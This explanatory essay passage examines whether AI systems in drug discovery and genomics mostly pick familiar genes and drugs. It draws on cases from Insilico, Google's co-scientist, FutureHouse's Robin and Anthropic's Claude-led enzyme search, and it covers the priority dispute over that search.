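Many of AI's best-known discoveries involve familiar genes and drugs, as would be expected if AI mostly repeated the literature's bias. But this is partly because of the tasks that people set.

Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used its own AI software to choose the gene TNIK as a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The software combined gene activity data with text from papers, patents and grants, and used the text partly to judge how novel each target was. Far fewer papers have been published on TNIK than on KRAS or MTOR, and it was not an established target for lung scarring. But biologists had already studied it in colorectal cancer, and chemists had made compounds that block its protein.

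Insilico's drug, rentosertib, has since given encouraging results. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial was small and its patients were divided among four groups, so it can't establish whether the drug works. TNIK is still a good example of AI choosing a gene that had been studied but wasn't among the most famous candidates.

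In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. In tests, it proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, including binimetinib, which blocks the heavily studied MEK proteins. It also proposed KIRA6, an experimental compound that researchers hadn't linked to that leukaemia. For liver scarring, it suggested targeting enzymes that control how cells package their DNA. Vorinostat, which doctors already use against a type of lymphoma, was one of the drugs that then worked in laboratory tissue.

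Robin, an AI system that the research organisation FutureHouse described in May 2025, proposed ripasudil as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Ripasudil was already used to treat glaucoma in Japan. When the researchers measured gene activity in eye cells treated with the drug, Robin's analysis highlighted ABCA1, which encodes a well-known cholesterol pump.

The Google and FutureHouse projects were partly searches for new uses of existing drugs. Nearly every existing drug acts on a protein that people have studied for years, so even an unbiased model would have named familiar ones. The new finding was the link between the drug and the disease. Similarly, the psoriasis project's new finding was the link between OXTR and psoriasis, since scientists have studied the oxytocin receptor extensively in other settings.

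A useful discovery can make the distribution of papers across genes more uneven. A paper on vorinostat and liver scarring adds to knowledge of the liver, but it also adds to the literature on already well-studied proteins. Someone who measured only the concentration of papers by gene would see just another paper on those proteins. Yet a patient with liver disease may benefit more from a new use for a well-understood drug than from the discovery of a new gene that no drug targets.

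We also can't tell from these cases how biased the systems are, because companies publicise their successes. We would need to compare the full lists of candidates, including those that failed or that nobody tested, with what scientists would have chosen without AI.

### A search that began with DNA instead of papers

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery that didn't start from a list of known genes or drugs. It came from a programme that uses Claude models to search DNA data for uncharacterised protein families. The discovery concerns viruses that infect bacteria, not human genes, but it tests whether an AI system can notice something that no published paper describes.

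*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's technical account. Standard software for searching DNA databases starts from a known system, finds its relatives and sorts them by features that someone specified in advance, so it can miss anything unusual that nobody thought to look for. Human experts can spot these oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

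The team chose to search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, identified 3,500 candidate systems and selected 20 for closer study. In one of the 20, an agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene.

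Yoon and colleagues report, based on records of the agents' work, that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA sequence directly. They also traced this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. In laboratory tests during a viral infection, the repeats produced separate pieces of RNA, so they probably have a function, though nobody knows what it is. There is no evidence that the system can edit genes.

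Human preferences influenced even this search. People chose the enzyme family, which was already famous for its uses in biotechnology. The Express Tribune notes that earlier studies had found the enzyme itself in a "jumbo phage", an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to connect the enzyme with the repeats and a neighbouring gene. This candidate may also have stood out because it resembles CRISPR, one of the best-known systems in biology.

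Other scientists had apparently also noticed the viral DNA pattern that Claude found. Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN that October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept unpublished work on the same viral patterns in a private Claude account. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that Anthropic took his work deliberately, and thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the company suggested.

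According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them, and that the company knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The technical report separates the search, which ran without human intervention, from the later analysis, which people directed while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

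The dispute matters because if Claude had already learned about the repeats, the discovery isn't evidence that it searched beyond the literature. The records of its work support Anthropic's account but don't settle the question, since a model that had read about the repeats might also examine the sequence before reporting them. Outside scientists can't compare the two sets of findings until the Copenhagen team publishes its results.

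If Anthropic is right, Claude and the Copenhagen team found the same pattern independently, and others may have found it too. Bot Mutiny quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, as saying, "Many of us know about these systems." So the agents could have found something absent from published papers while still looking where specialists were already looking. Anthropic could check this by comparing the 3,500 candidates with the final 20 to see what share of each belonged to enzyme families already published on. If the share was much higher among the 20, the agents favoured familiar families even when they worked from raw DNA.
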